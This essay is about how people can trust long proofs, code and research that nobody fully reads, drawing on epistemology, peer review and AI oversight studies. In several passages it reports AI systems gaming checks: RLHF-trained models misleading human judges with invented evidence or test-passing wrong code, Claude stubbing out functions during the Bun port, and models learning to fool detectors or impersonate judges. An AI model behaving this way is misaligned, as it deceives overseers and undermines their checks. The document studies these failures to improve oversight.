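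In Christiano's scheme, the system starts with cases x₁, x₂ and so on, whose correct answers y₁, y₂ and so on are known. It then looks for a text Z that makes this score as high as possible:

log P(Z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z).

P(Z) is how plausible people find the text before they see the cases. P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Z) is the probability they would assign to the correct answer in case i if they believed the text, and the sum runs over all the cases. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the cases are independent, because taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum. People then use the best text to judge a random sample of new cases, and a model learns from those judgements to judge the rest as they would.

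Suppose the cases are claimed proofs from 2008 that experts have already checked. Text A says "Distrust a proof that would also prove something false", and text B says "Distrust a proof that isn't written in TeX". People give A a plausibility of 1 in 100 and B 1 in 100,000. But in this collection, people who follow B give the correct verdict a probability of 99 per cent on each proof, compared with 95 per cent for people who follow A.

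| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, log P(Z) | −4.6 | −11.5 |
| Fit to 100 proofs | −5.1 | −1.0 |
| Score with 100 proofs | −9.7 | −12.5 |
| Score with 200 proofs | −14.9 | −13.5 |

With 100 proofs, A wins because people find it much more plausible. A is the right choice for AI-written proofs, which would all pass the TeX test. With 200 proofs of the same kind, B wins. Human judgement can therefore outweigh a misleading pattern in a small collection, but not in a large enough one with the same bias. Adding wrong proofs written in TeX would fix the problem, but someone would have to think of including them.

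A short text may also be too simple to compete with what a large model learns. Christiano suggested that Z could be as long as a library. People could still use it for a single case by looking up the relevant pages, perhaps with the help of a debate between AI systems. But to estimate P(Z), they have to judge the whole library, which is much harder. It is another text too long to read, and small doubts about each statement add up, as they do over the 1,000 steps.

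A model could summarise the library or answer questions about it, but the checker would then have to trust that model. According to *notes on learning the prior*, Christiano later became more sceptical of compressing a large Z in this way, and Geoffrey Irving thinks Z may end up being the weights of a neural network. People would then need tools to interpret the weights and would lose the main advantage of readable rules.

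### When a learned rule stops working

Rules drawn from checked cases can be very reliable for similar cases. Suppose experts read 300 arguments, chosen at random from those a rule accepts in a large collection, and find no mistakes. If 1 per cent or more of the arguments the rule accepts were wrong, the experts would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of finding none. So if the experts' verdicts were right, it is reasonable to use the rule on the rest of that collection. The result is much weaker evidence about arguments from another source, or from the same source after it has learned about the rule.

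Suppose a heuristic accepts 1 per cent of wrong arguments, and a prover with a false claim keeps writing wrong arguments until one passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes within N attempts is 1 − 0.99ᴺ. That is about 10 per cent after 10 attempts, 63 per cent after 100 and over 99 per cent after 500. The heuristic is still as accurate on ordinary arguments, so testing it on those wouldn't reveal the problem.

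A fixed rule always gives the same verdict on a given argument, so the prover can test arguments in advance and submit one that passes. Random tests such as Freivalds' don't have this weakness, as long as the checker makes its random choices after the prover has committed to an answer.

Training can have the same effect even if nobody intends to cheat, because it repeatedly favours whatever gets a good score. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the solver learned to impersonate the judge. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) warns that a model smarter than its catastrophe detector could learn to fool the detector. ARC is willing to use ordinary samples to learn what people ask an AI system, because nobody has optimised those questions to deceive anyone. But it doesn't want to use samples to judge the model, because training has shaped the model to look good to people, "and quite possibly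 to fool us", as ARC writes in its overview.

A checker can make selection harder by keeping the rule secret and allowing one submission per claim. But a capable prover may be able to guess the rule by seeing which arguments the checker accepts, then practise on its own copy of the rule. The checker can also have experts read a random tenth of the accepted arguments in full. That would eventually reveal that the rule had stopped working, but by then the checker would probably have accepted several false claims.

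## Relying on others who have checked

Most people who accept a long argument haven't read or tested it themselves, but rely on someone who has. Engineers use theorems they couldn't prove, and mathematicians build on results whose proofs they have never read. *Why do we believe theorems?* (2014) points out that mathematicians often have to form a belief about a result without access to a proof, so they use indirect evidence. In the running example, someone who has read none of the 1,000 steps might hear that five reviewers looked at the argument and found nothing wrong. The strength of this evidence depends on how carefully each reviewer read the argument and whether they would all overlook the same mistake.

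### Knowledge that no one person has

Suppose A has evidence for a claim and B doesn't. The philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that B can still rationally believe the claim if B has good reasons to think that A has good reasons to believe it. This holds even if B could never do, judge or understand A's research. Otherwise, Hardwig wrote, we would have to say that the more a culture knows, the less rational its members are, because each can hold only a tiny part of the evidence.

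Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper on short-lived "charmed" particles, which had 99 authors. William Bugg, a co-author, told him that building the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps another 50. Five groups then searched more than two million pictures and ended up with 47 events. Many of the authors wouldn't know how their colleagues got a given number in the paper. None of them could have revised the theory in light of the results, and most theorists couldn't have run the experiment.

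Hardwig reduced this to a chain of five people. A knows m, and B knows n. C knows that A knows m and that m implies o. D knows that B knows n, that C knows o, and that n and o together imply p. E knows only that D knows p. Hardwig asked whether anybody knows p if nobody has the evidence for all of it. He saw two possible answers. Either D and E know p without having the evidence, or the group knows p and no individual does. He thought philosophers might find the second easier to accept, but he left the choice to the reader.

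Doubt builds up along this chain of people as it does along a chain of steps. If each of the five is independently 98 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 90 per cent.

Hardwig also claimed that B's reasons for trusting A are not evidence for p. He reasoned that the case for p is no stronger after B learns about A than before. That seems right about the case experts could publish, but not about what B should believe. If A is more likely to endorse true claims than false ones, A's endorsement should make B more confident in p, as any other evidence would. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) treats endorsements this way.

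The other main dispute is whether such trust has to be blind, as Hardwig put it in a second paper in 1991. Goldman replies that people who lack an expert's reasons can still have their own reasons for thinking that one expert is better informed than another. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley defend a default right to believe what others tell us unless we have grounds for doubt. Kappel's *Believing on Trust* (2014) proposes a way for trust itself to support justified belief and knowledge. A default right to believe is risky when the prover may be dishonest, and Goldman points out that it doesn't help when two experts contradict each other.

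### Choosing between experts

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts. One is how they argue. A novice can't assess the technical statements, but may notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves objections unanswered. Speed and polish are much weaker signs, because people can rehearse them and language models write quickly and fluently whether or not they are right. A novice can also count the other experts on each side, check the two experts' credentials and what specialists think of them, and ask who gains from each answer.

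For the last of these, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, but in only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may pay mainly for studies of drugs that already look promising. Still, a reader who knows only the sponsor has good reason to give favourable company-sponsored studies less weight.

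Goldman thinks the fifth kind of evidence, an expert's track record, may be the most useful. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the predicted eclipse happens. Long arguments seldom yield predictions that are so easy to check, but a reviewer's record can include papers they approved that were later found to be wrong.

Counting heads is more treacherous than it looks. Suppose expert X endorses 90 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. X's endorsement then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by three, which raises an even chance to 75 per cent. If a second expert, Y, agrees, we multiply the odds again, by

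P(Y endorses | X endorses, claim true) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, claim false).

| How Y reaches a verdict on claims X has endorsed | Factor | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Judges independently, and as well as X | 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 | 90% |
| Starts from X's reasons but tests them, endorsing 90% of the true claims and 50% of the false ones | 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 | 84% |
| Agrees with X 80% of the time, whether or not the claim is true | 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 | 75% |

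Goldman calls Y in the last row a *non-discriminating reflector* of X. A thousand such people would add no evidence to X's verdict, even though each of them is right about as often as X is. A few experts who have each done the work can therefore outweigh a much larger group who have followed a leader. The middle row shows that Y doesn't have to start from scratch to add evidence, as long as Y is able to notice when X is wrong.

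### What an expert can check from the text

Published proofs can make trust in the author unnecessary. In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, Easwaran (2009) asks why mathematicians accept enormous proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, that almost certainly contain errors, but reject probabilistic arguments with less than one chance in a billion of being wrong. He argues that a proof should be *transferable*, meaning that a relevant expert should become convinced by considering the steps alone, without having to know how the author found them or whether the author is reliable.

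His main example is a test for prime numbers. To test a large number, we pick smaller ones at random and do a quick calculation with each. If the large number isn't prime, the calculation will show this for at least three-quarters of the smaller ones, so a non-prime passes 20 rounds less than once in a trillion times. But a reader who sees the 20 numbers in a paper can't tell whether the author picked them at random or searched for 20 that would let the large number pass. Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that such arguments do transfer under any suitable definition. A reader can repeat the test with new random numbers, but is then relying on their own test rather than the one in the paper.

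Easwaran concedes that for exceptionally long proofs, or proofs that draw on several fields, every mathematician may have to accept some parts on testimony. He cares that no particular step depends on testimony, meaning that an expert who doubts a step can check it. This property is valuable when nobody trusts the prover, but it only ensures that experts could check the proof. Someone who relies on a published proof also needs to know what checking they have done.

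### How referees read a proof

Referees often check much less than outsiders might assume. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson wrote in 2008 that "Many (I think most) papers in most refereed journals are not refereed." He meant that the referee reads the introduction and the results, glances at the proofs and recommends publication if everything seems fine. Christian Geist and colleagues surveyed editors of mathematics journals in 2010 for *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*. The editors rated it more important for referees to judge whether results are new than to check whether they are correct. About half thought referees should check some of the arguments in detail but not necessarily all.

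Line Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians about their refereeing and published the results in 2017. The mathematicians typically began by comparing the outline of a proof with what they already knew. For each intermediate result, they asked whether it was plausible and whether the kind of methods used could prove it. If so, they usually moved on, reading line by line only the parts that looked surprising or suspicious. Seven people is a small sample, but their accounts fit the survey.

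This is a sensible use of a referee's time, and Andersen concluded that published proofs often contain minor errors but rarely ones that nobody can repair. For example, Bruce Kleiner and John Lott worked through Grigori Perelman's papers proving the Poincaré conjecture and found incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but no problem that his own methods couldn't fix. Mathematicians still credit Perelman with the theorem. Acceptance by a journal therefore means something like "probably right in outline", not that a referee has checked every step.

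When several referees concentrate on the steps that look surprising, they can all miss the same error. Suppose 200 of a proof's 1,000 steps look surprising and the other 800 look routine. Three referees will study much the same 200 steps, and none will look closely at a false step among the other 800. Adding referees doesn't fix this unless somebody assigns them to the routine parts. The problem is worse for AI-written proofs if, as some mathematicians complain, their hard steps look as routine as the easy ones.

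Mathematicians are choosier about results they use in their own work. Easwaran describes a division of labour in which they want to verify whatever is central to their research but will take a tangential result from another field on trust. According to a summary in the Diversity Reading List, an online guide to philosophy texts, Andersen and colleagues argue that a mathematician who waits until several experts have checked a proof before relying on it protects her own work, and the work of everyone who builds on hers, from errors. This protection is weaker if the experts did not check the proof independently.

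### The dispute over the abc conjecture

Experts who have looked at the same proof sometimes disagree for years. The *abc conjecture* concerns sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor. It compares c with the product of the primes that divide a, b or c, each counted once. For 4 + 11 = 15, this product is 2 × 11 × 3 × 5 = 330, which is much larger than c. For 5 + 27 = 32, it is 5 × 3 × 2 = 30, which is smaller than c. The conjecture says that c is rarely much larger than the product. More precisely, if we raise the product to any fixed power greater than 1, c exceeds the result for only finitely many sums.

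In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a 600-page proof on his website, based on a theory of his own that other specialists couldn't follow. According to *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020), his reputation led many mathematicians to assume that the proof was sound and that they needed to catch up. Workshops in 2015 and 2016, which Mochizuki refused to attend, didn't help them understand it. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two respected German mathematicians, met him and concluded that the proof had a gap that nobody could repair. Mochizuki replied that the gap came from their simplifications of his work.

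In April 2020 the journal of Mochizuki's institute accepted the proof. The Japan Times' *Genius triumphs* reported that the proof "has finally been validated" and, further down, that Scholze's view was unchanged. According to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, most mathematicians in the field still consider the conjecture open and the theory flawed, and hardly any expert is willing to comment. Benjamin Collas, a French mathematician in Kyoto, is organising an international research year for 2027 and 2028 so that people can work together on related ideas outside the disputed theory. He told Spektrum that the difficulty is social as well as mathematical.

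An outsider can apply Goldman's list to this dispute, with mixed results.

| Evidence | For Mochizuki | Against him |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | He has replied to the objection | Two specialists identified a particular gap, and his reply persuaded few others |
| Numbers | Colleagues in Kyoto examined the proof and endorsed it | Most of the field considers the conjecture unproved |
| Credentials | A full professor at 32, with a medal from the Japan Academy | Scholze holds a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics |
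| Interests | The editors say that he took no part in the journal's decision | He is the journal's editor in chief, and his own institute publishes it |
| Track record | Strong | Also strong |

The number of mathematicians who doubt the proof is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them have probably not read its 600 pages. If they doubt it because Scholze and Stix do, they are reflectors in Goldman's sense, and their doubt adds very little. The same goes for anyone who believes the proof because Kyoto University announced it. The failed workshops are better evidence, because the specialists who attended tried to follow the argument for themselves. By Easwaran's standard, a proof that leaves so many competent readers unconvinced falls short, even if it is correct.

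So an outsider has good reason not to rely on the abc conjecture as a theorem, and a weaker reason to believe that the proof is wrong. Hardwig advises suspending judgement when experts are divided, which is easy enough here because few people outside number theory need an answer. In the terms of debate, an opponent has already pointed to the step, but no judge whom both sides accept can assess it. A formal proof could change that, but someone who understands the theory would have to write it, and both sides would have to agree that its definitions are the right ones.

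### Five reviewers with the same blind spot

Suppose five reviewers read an argument that has one flaw, and each misses the flaw 30 per cent of the time. If their misses are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent. Now suppose that one flaw in ten is of a kind that everyone misses. For each reviewer to miss 30 per cent overall, they must miss two-ninths of the other flaws, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.3. The chance that n reviewers all miss the flaw is then

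0.1 + 0.9 × (2/9)ⁿ.

| Reviewers | All miss the flaw, if independent | All miss it, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10% |

Each reviewer misses 30 per cent in both groups, so nobody could tell the groups apart by testing reviewers one at a time. The second group gains almost nothing from adding reviewers after the third.

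Before any review, the chance that every step of the 1,000-step argument is right is 37 per cent. Suppose, for simplicity, that a flawed argument has just one flaw and that reviewers never object to a correct one. Approval by five independent reviewers then raises the chance to 99.6 per cent. If the reviewers have the shared blind spot, their approval raises it only to 85 per cent.

The *Condorcet jury theorem*, from 1785, is the classic argument for trusting groups. If voters are independent and each is right with the same probability above one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 84 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 more than 99.99 per cent. But with the blind spot, the majority misses at least one flaw in ten, whatever the size of the group.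 And when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger group does worse.

Reviewers can all miss the same error for ordinary reasons. If they trained in the same field, they may all believe a lemma that is false in some unusual case. If they all start with the same summary, they can all pass over the sentence that hides the false step. Using the same tool has the same effect. Separately written tools reduce this risk but don't remove it. In July 2026, for example, a false proof got past two Lean kernels.

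Deference among reviewers can do as much damage as a shared education. Suppose the first reviewer misses 30 per cent of flaws. The next four know that a respected colleague has approved the argument, so they read it casually and each miss 80 per cent of whatever flaws remain. All five then miss a flaw about 12 per cent of the time, roughly 50 times as often as five independent reviewers who each miss 30 per cent. An editor can prevent this fairly easily by collecting every verdict before any reviewer sees another's.

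Incentives are harder to fix. A reviewer who approves a paper can finish quickly and annoys nobody, while one who objects has to write out the reasons, deal with the author's reply and perhaps admit to a mistake. If all five reviewers are under this pressure, all will lean towards approval when unsure.

### When the reviewers are language models

Language models are the obvious reviewers for text that no person has time to read, and adding ten more costs very little. How much the extra models help depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company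 had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues similarly found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge tends to favour models that resemble it. So as models improve, each reviewer on a panel may get better while the panel adds less and less to what its best member could find alone.

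Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with different moves of a puzzle, which is a little more encouraging. But the puzzle had a single right answer at each step, and the two studies from 2025 used mostly short questions rather than long proofs. Models could share errors at a quite different rate when checking a 1,000-step argument, so anyone who relies on a panel of models should measure that rate on long arguments.

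The useful figure is how often two models miss the same flaw. Suppose each misses 30 per cent of flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss 9 per cent, and the second model catches 70 per cent of the flaws the first misses. If a test shows that both miss 20 per cent, the second catches only a third of the flaws the first misses. The worst arrangement is probably to have a model review arguments written by a copy of itself, because whatever misunderstanding led one copy to write a false step is likely to make the other accept it.

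### What makes a report of checking worth more

"Five experts have checked it" could mean that they read every line or only the introduction. A reviewer's report is much more useful if it states which steps they read, how closely, and what they took for granted. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the reviewers covered the whole argument or all read the same part. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false and equally likely to be anywhere. Five reviewers each have time to study 200 steps, and each catches 90 per cent of the false steps they study. If each studies a different fifth of the argument, they have a 90 per cent chance of catching the false step. If they all study the same fifth, the chance is at most 20 per cent.

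A good recent example is the checking of Levent Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes a public page where Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded each check. By 22 November 2026, all 175,187 modules of the code had compiled, and the five central theorems used only the three standard axioms. Somebody had also rebuilt the project on an isolated machine and got an identical proof file of more than 61.5 billion bytes. Two runs with Lean's official kernel were still unfinished, although that kernel had already accepted every module separately.

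A reader can learn from this which checks were complete and which were not, and can repeat any of them. The details also let a reader catch mistakes in news reports. ENTER.CO reports that two of the checking programs, nanoda and con-leche, have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. According to Mint, the joint statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities instead lists con-leche and con-ron. The difference matters because nanoda had accepted a false proof in July.

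Even a detailed report doesn't show how many flaws the reviewers missed. Researchers can estimate this by planting errors in a paper and counting how many reviewers catch. Sara Schroter and colleagues did this with 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*, in a study published in 2008. The first paper they sent out contained nine major errors, and reviewers found 2.58 of them on average, a miss rate of about 71 per cent. Training the reviewers made little difference. These were medical papers rather than proofs, but the result is a reason to want a measurement before assuming that reviewers miss 30 per cent of errors.

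A novice can use planted errors to score an expert without understanding the subject, because whoever planted the errors knows where they are. In Goldman's example, a novice can similarly check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse by watching for it. But a short test gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 per cent. Estimating it to within about five percentage points would take more than 300 planted errors.

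A short test is much better at exposing a shared blind spot. If five independent reviewers each miss any given error 30 per cent of the time, the chance that all five miss the same two or more errors in a test of 20 is about one in 900. If that happens, the reviewers almost certainly aren't independent. The organiser can then look at the missed errors and find a reviewer with a different background who catches them.

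It is hard to plant errors that resemble real ones. A reversed inequality is easy to plant and fairly easy to find, while a real flaw may be a missing condition that the author never thought of. An AI system can easily plant thousands of errors, but they may be the kind that similar systems notice, which would make AI reviewers look better than they are. Errors that people later found in published arguments make a more realistic test, as long as the reviewers haven't seen the corrections.

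Two teams that work separately can also estimate how many flaws they have both missed. Suppose one finds 12 flaws in a long argument, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams found 16, so about four remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. The estimate leaves out flaws that neither team could have recognised, so it is too low if the teams share a blind spot. To reduce this risk, the teams should differ in training and tools. They also shouldn't talk to each other until both have finished.

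Making the full argument, the code and the data public makes checking easier, because people whom nobody thought to invite can look for faults. Most of them need a reason to spend the time, and a reward for each confirmed fault provides one. It also offsets the usual pressure to approve. The reward should depend on confirmation, because critics who gain from any convincing objection learn to invent objections, as the AI critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiments did. A large unclaimed reward is some evidence that the argument is sound, but only if capable people tried to claim it. The organiser should therefore also pay some reviewers for their time, whatever they find, and publish what each of them read.

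## Reviewing code and research at a scale no one can read

A reviewer of a proof knows what it is supposed to establish, but most programs and research papers don't come with a statement of what would make them correct. Nobody has written down everything a web server should do, or what makes a paper worth publishing, so no software can settle whether either one is right. Reviewers have to decide part of what "correct" means as they read.

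### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Most of it was in the language Zig until May 2026, when its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that this would have taken three engineers about a year. It took 11 days, with one engineer supervising up to 64 copies of Claude. The translation added about a million lines, which would take one person ten years to read at the pace assumed earlier for the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

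Sumner, who works for Anthropic, checked the code in several ways without reading all of it. He and Claude wrote a translation guide and tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two other copies of Claude checked every change for mistakes. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were instructed to assume it was wrong. The new program also had to pass Bun's existing tests on six platforms. There were more than 60,000 tests, with about 1.4 million individual checks on one platform. Sumner also read a lot of the new code beside the old, and when a mistake kept recurring, he changed the instructions that had led to it instead of correcting the code by hand.

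These checks missed at least 19 faults, which the team has since fixed. In one, the new line of code looked almost identical to the old one but sat inside a kind of check that Rust leaves out of the release version, so the feature worked in the debugging version but sometimes broke in the release version.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and so has a stake in the dispute, objects to the reliance on tests. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks why tests that let so many bugs through in the old code should be good enough for a million unreviewed lines. "Unreviewed" is an exaggeration, but he is right that the tests can't show that the new code has no bugs. They are better for the narrower purpose of checking whether the new program behaves like the old one. A program written from scratch would have no old version to compare it with.

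Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports another complaint, that the developers altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says they skipped or deleted none, but that doesn't address whether they altered any. Some alterations may be legitimate. One test checked that Bun would give up on data nested 25,000 levels deep, and it failed because the Rust version needed less memory and could read the data. Somebody has to look at each altered test to tell whether the change was legitimate.

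Sumner merged the translation into the main code on 14 May but did not treat it as ready for release. Anthropic began shipping it inside its programming tool, Claude Code, in June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in the program. The public release came on 20 August. The announcement (Bun, 2026) gives results on tests from Node.js, an older program that Bun is meant to replace. These tests are useful evidence because other people wrote them. Several large modules pass 97 per cent of their tests, but one passes only 28 of 81.

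### When changes outnumber reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in *pull requests*, proposed changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate AI's effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, adjusting for changes over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

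Output per developer doubled by the tenth month, and by the more cautious estimate, AI accounts for a factor of about 1.5. The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21 | 44 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
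| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, which is somewhat reassuring. But developers undo a change only if they notice a problem, and they have fewer chances to notice one when they read less. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but that they can't rule out slower damage. The company had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other companies may see different effects.

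Bun may have a similar backlog. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, counted more than 5,000 open pull requests. In one month, the project's main bot made 15,800 commits, or recorded changes, while Sumner made 790.

### What passing the tests shows

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If a sorting program is tested on only three lists, a program that just stores the three right answers will pass. In a less blatant case, during the Bun port, Sumner asked for every part of the code to compile, and Claude replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders. It also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds, so Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

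Programmers choose the tests, and an AI system often keeps changing the program until they all pass. Passing them is then only weak evidence that the program works on other inputs. Tests the system has never seen provide better evidence. These are easy to make when the program is a translation of an older one, because running the old program on any new input gives the expected result.

People tend to write simple tests, and a model can learn to write wrong programs that pass them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. Before this training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test that a human evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, which the model had never seen. One such program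 passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, while the program the model wrote before the training passed 58.3 per cent.

A right answer can hide a bad method in science too. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) estimates that the three strongest models it examined used illegitimate shortcuts in about 37 per cent of their solutions in mathematics, 22 per cent in physics and 38 per cent in chemistry.

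### Two research papers by AI agents

Research papers don't even have a test suite, and polished prose is no longer a sign of careful work. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) therefore wants reviewers to mostly ignore the prose.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a much more demanding kind of review. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was how to detect that a model for analysing tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

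The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

In the paper on tables, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap". David Africa noticed that the personality traits in the other paper looked hand-picked and that one measure might be circular. Rerunning the code wouldn't have exposed these faults, because they were in what the agents chose to measure and what they concluded from it. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, which probably helped them see what a fair experiment would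 require.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults, including the hand-picked traits. But the reviewers listed the serious faults among many minor ones and mostly recommended a "weak reject". The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether any of the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

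Two papers are a small sample. The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on a repeat of one question. Ordinary peer review wouldn't necessarily be more reliable. Kirgis and colleagues note that in both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

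### How often people accept wrong work

Few reviewers know a question as well as Nguyen and Africa did. Wen and colleagues measured how well people judge AI output in a few minutes, and what happens when developers train a model to win approval. Thirty-five people judged answers about long passages, with three minutes per answer, and ten students judged programs, with ten minutes per program. In the table, the share of wrong answers that people accepted covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

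| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Arguments like those that careful human judges had accepted | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Replies like those that chatbot users had preferred | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests, as a stand-in for human checks | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models more accurate, but people approved of their output more often. On the reading questions, the models had learned to invent more plausible evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer. People spent at least as long on the trained models' output, so laziness doesn't explain the higher approval. These were small models from before 2025 and the time limits were tight, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. Training probably still has this effect, though,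 because developers still train models on human approval.

*EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could find errors planted in some of an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos. The experts caught only 44 per cent of the errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct assessments.

How error-prone reviewers believe an author to be also affects how much they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment where reviewers checked drafts with an error rate of 30 per cent. The reviewers were apparently language models, so people may behave differently. When they knew the true rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews and no wrong figure got through. When they were told the rate was 3 per cent, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the drafts went out with a wrong figure. Reviewers corrected the mistake whenever they looked up a line that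 exposed it, so wrong figures got through only when they hadn't looked up such a line.

### Criticising the critics

A model can help by pointing a reviewer to possible faults, as one did in OpenAI's 2022 experiment with summaries. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also invented some. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones.

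DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, adds a model that checks the criticisms. One model, the critic, lists the faults in a natural-language proof and scores the proof. DeepSeek at first rewarded the critic for matching experts' scores, but a critic can correctly give a bad proof a low score while inventing the faults it lists. So a second model checks whether the faults are real, and the critic's reward depends on that too. The second model's average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, and the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before. The ratings would not reflect any mistakes that the two models share.

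Human experts give a more independent measure. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts at finding unsound reasoning behind right answers. The model scored 0.90 on F1, a measure that combines missed flaws and false objections. If the two errors were equally common, it missed one flaw in ten, and one in ten of its objections was false. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found a much less even balance on customer-service tasks. A model judge passed 39.9 per cent of the tasks that people had marked as failed, and failed only 1.8 per cent of those people had judged good.

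False objections are hard to count. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted false claims in source documents, then had model judges look for errors in answers based on them. The study reviewed 25 cases in which a judge had objected to an answer that avoided the planted claim. None was a false alarm, and in 22 the judge had found another real error. Studies that count every unexpected objection as false may therefore make critics look less accurate than they are.

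Authors have also used AI critics to check their papers before submitting them. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports on trials of a Google tool at two 2026 conferences, in which 35.4 per cent of theory-paper authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. This result shows that critics can find serious problems, but not how many they miss.

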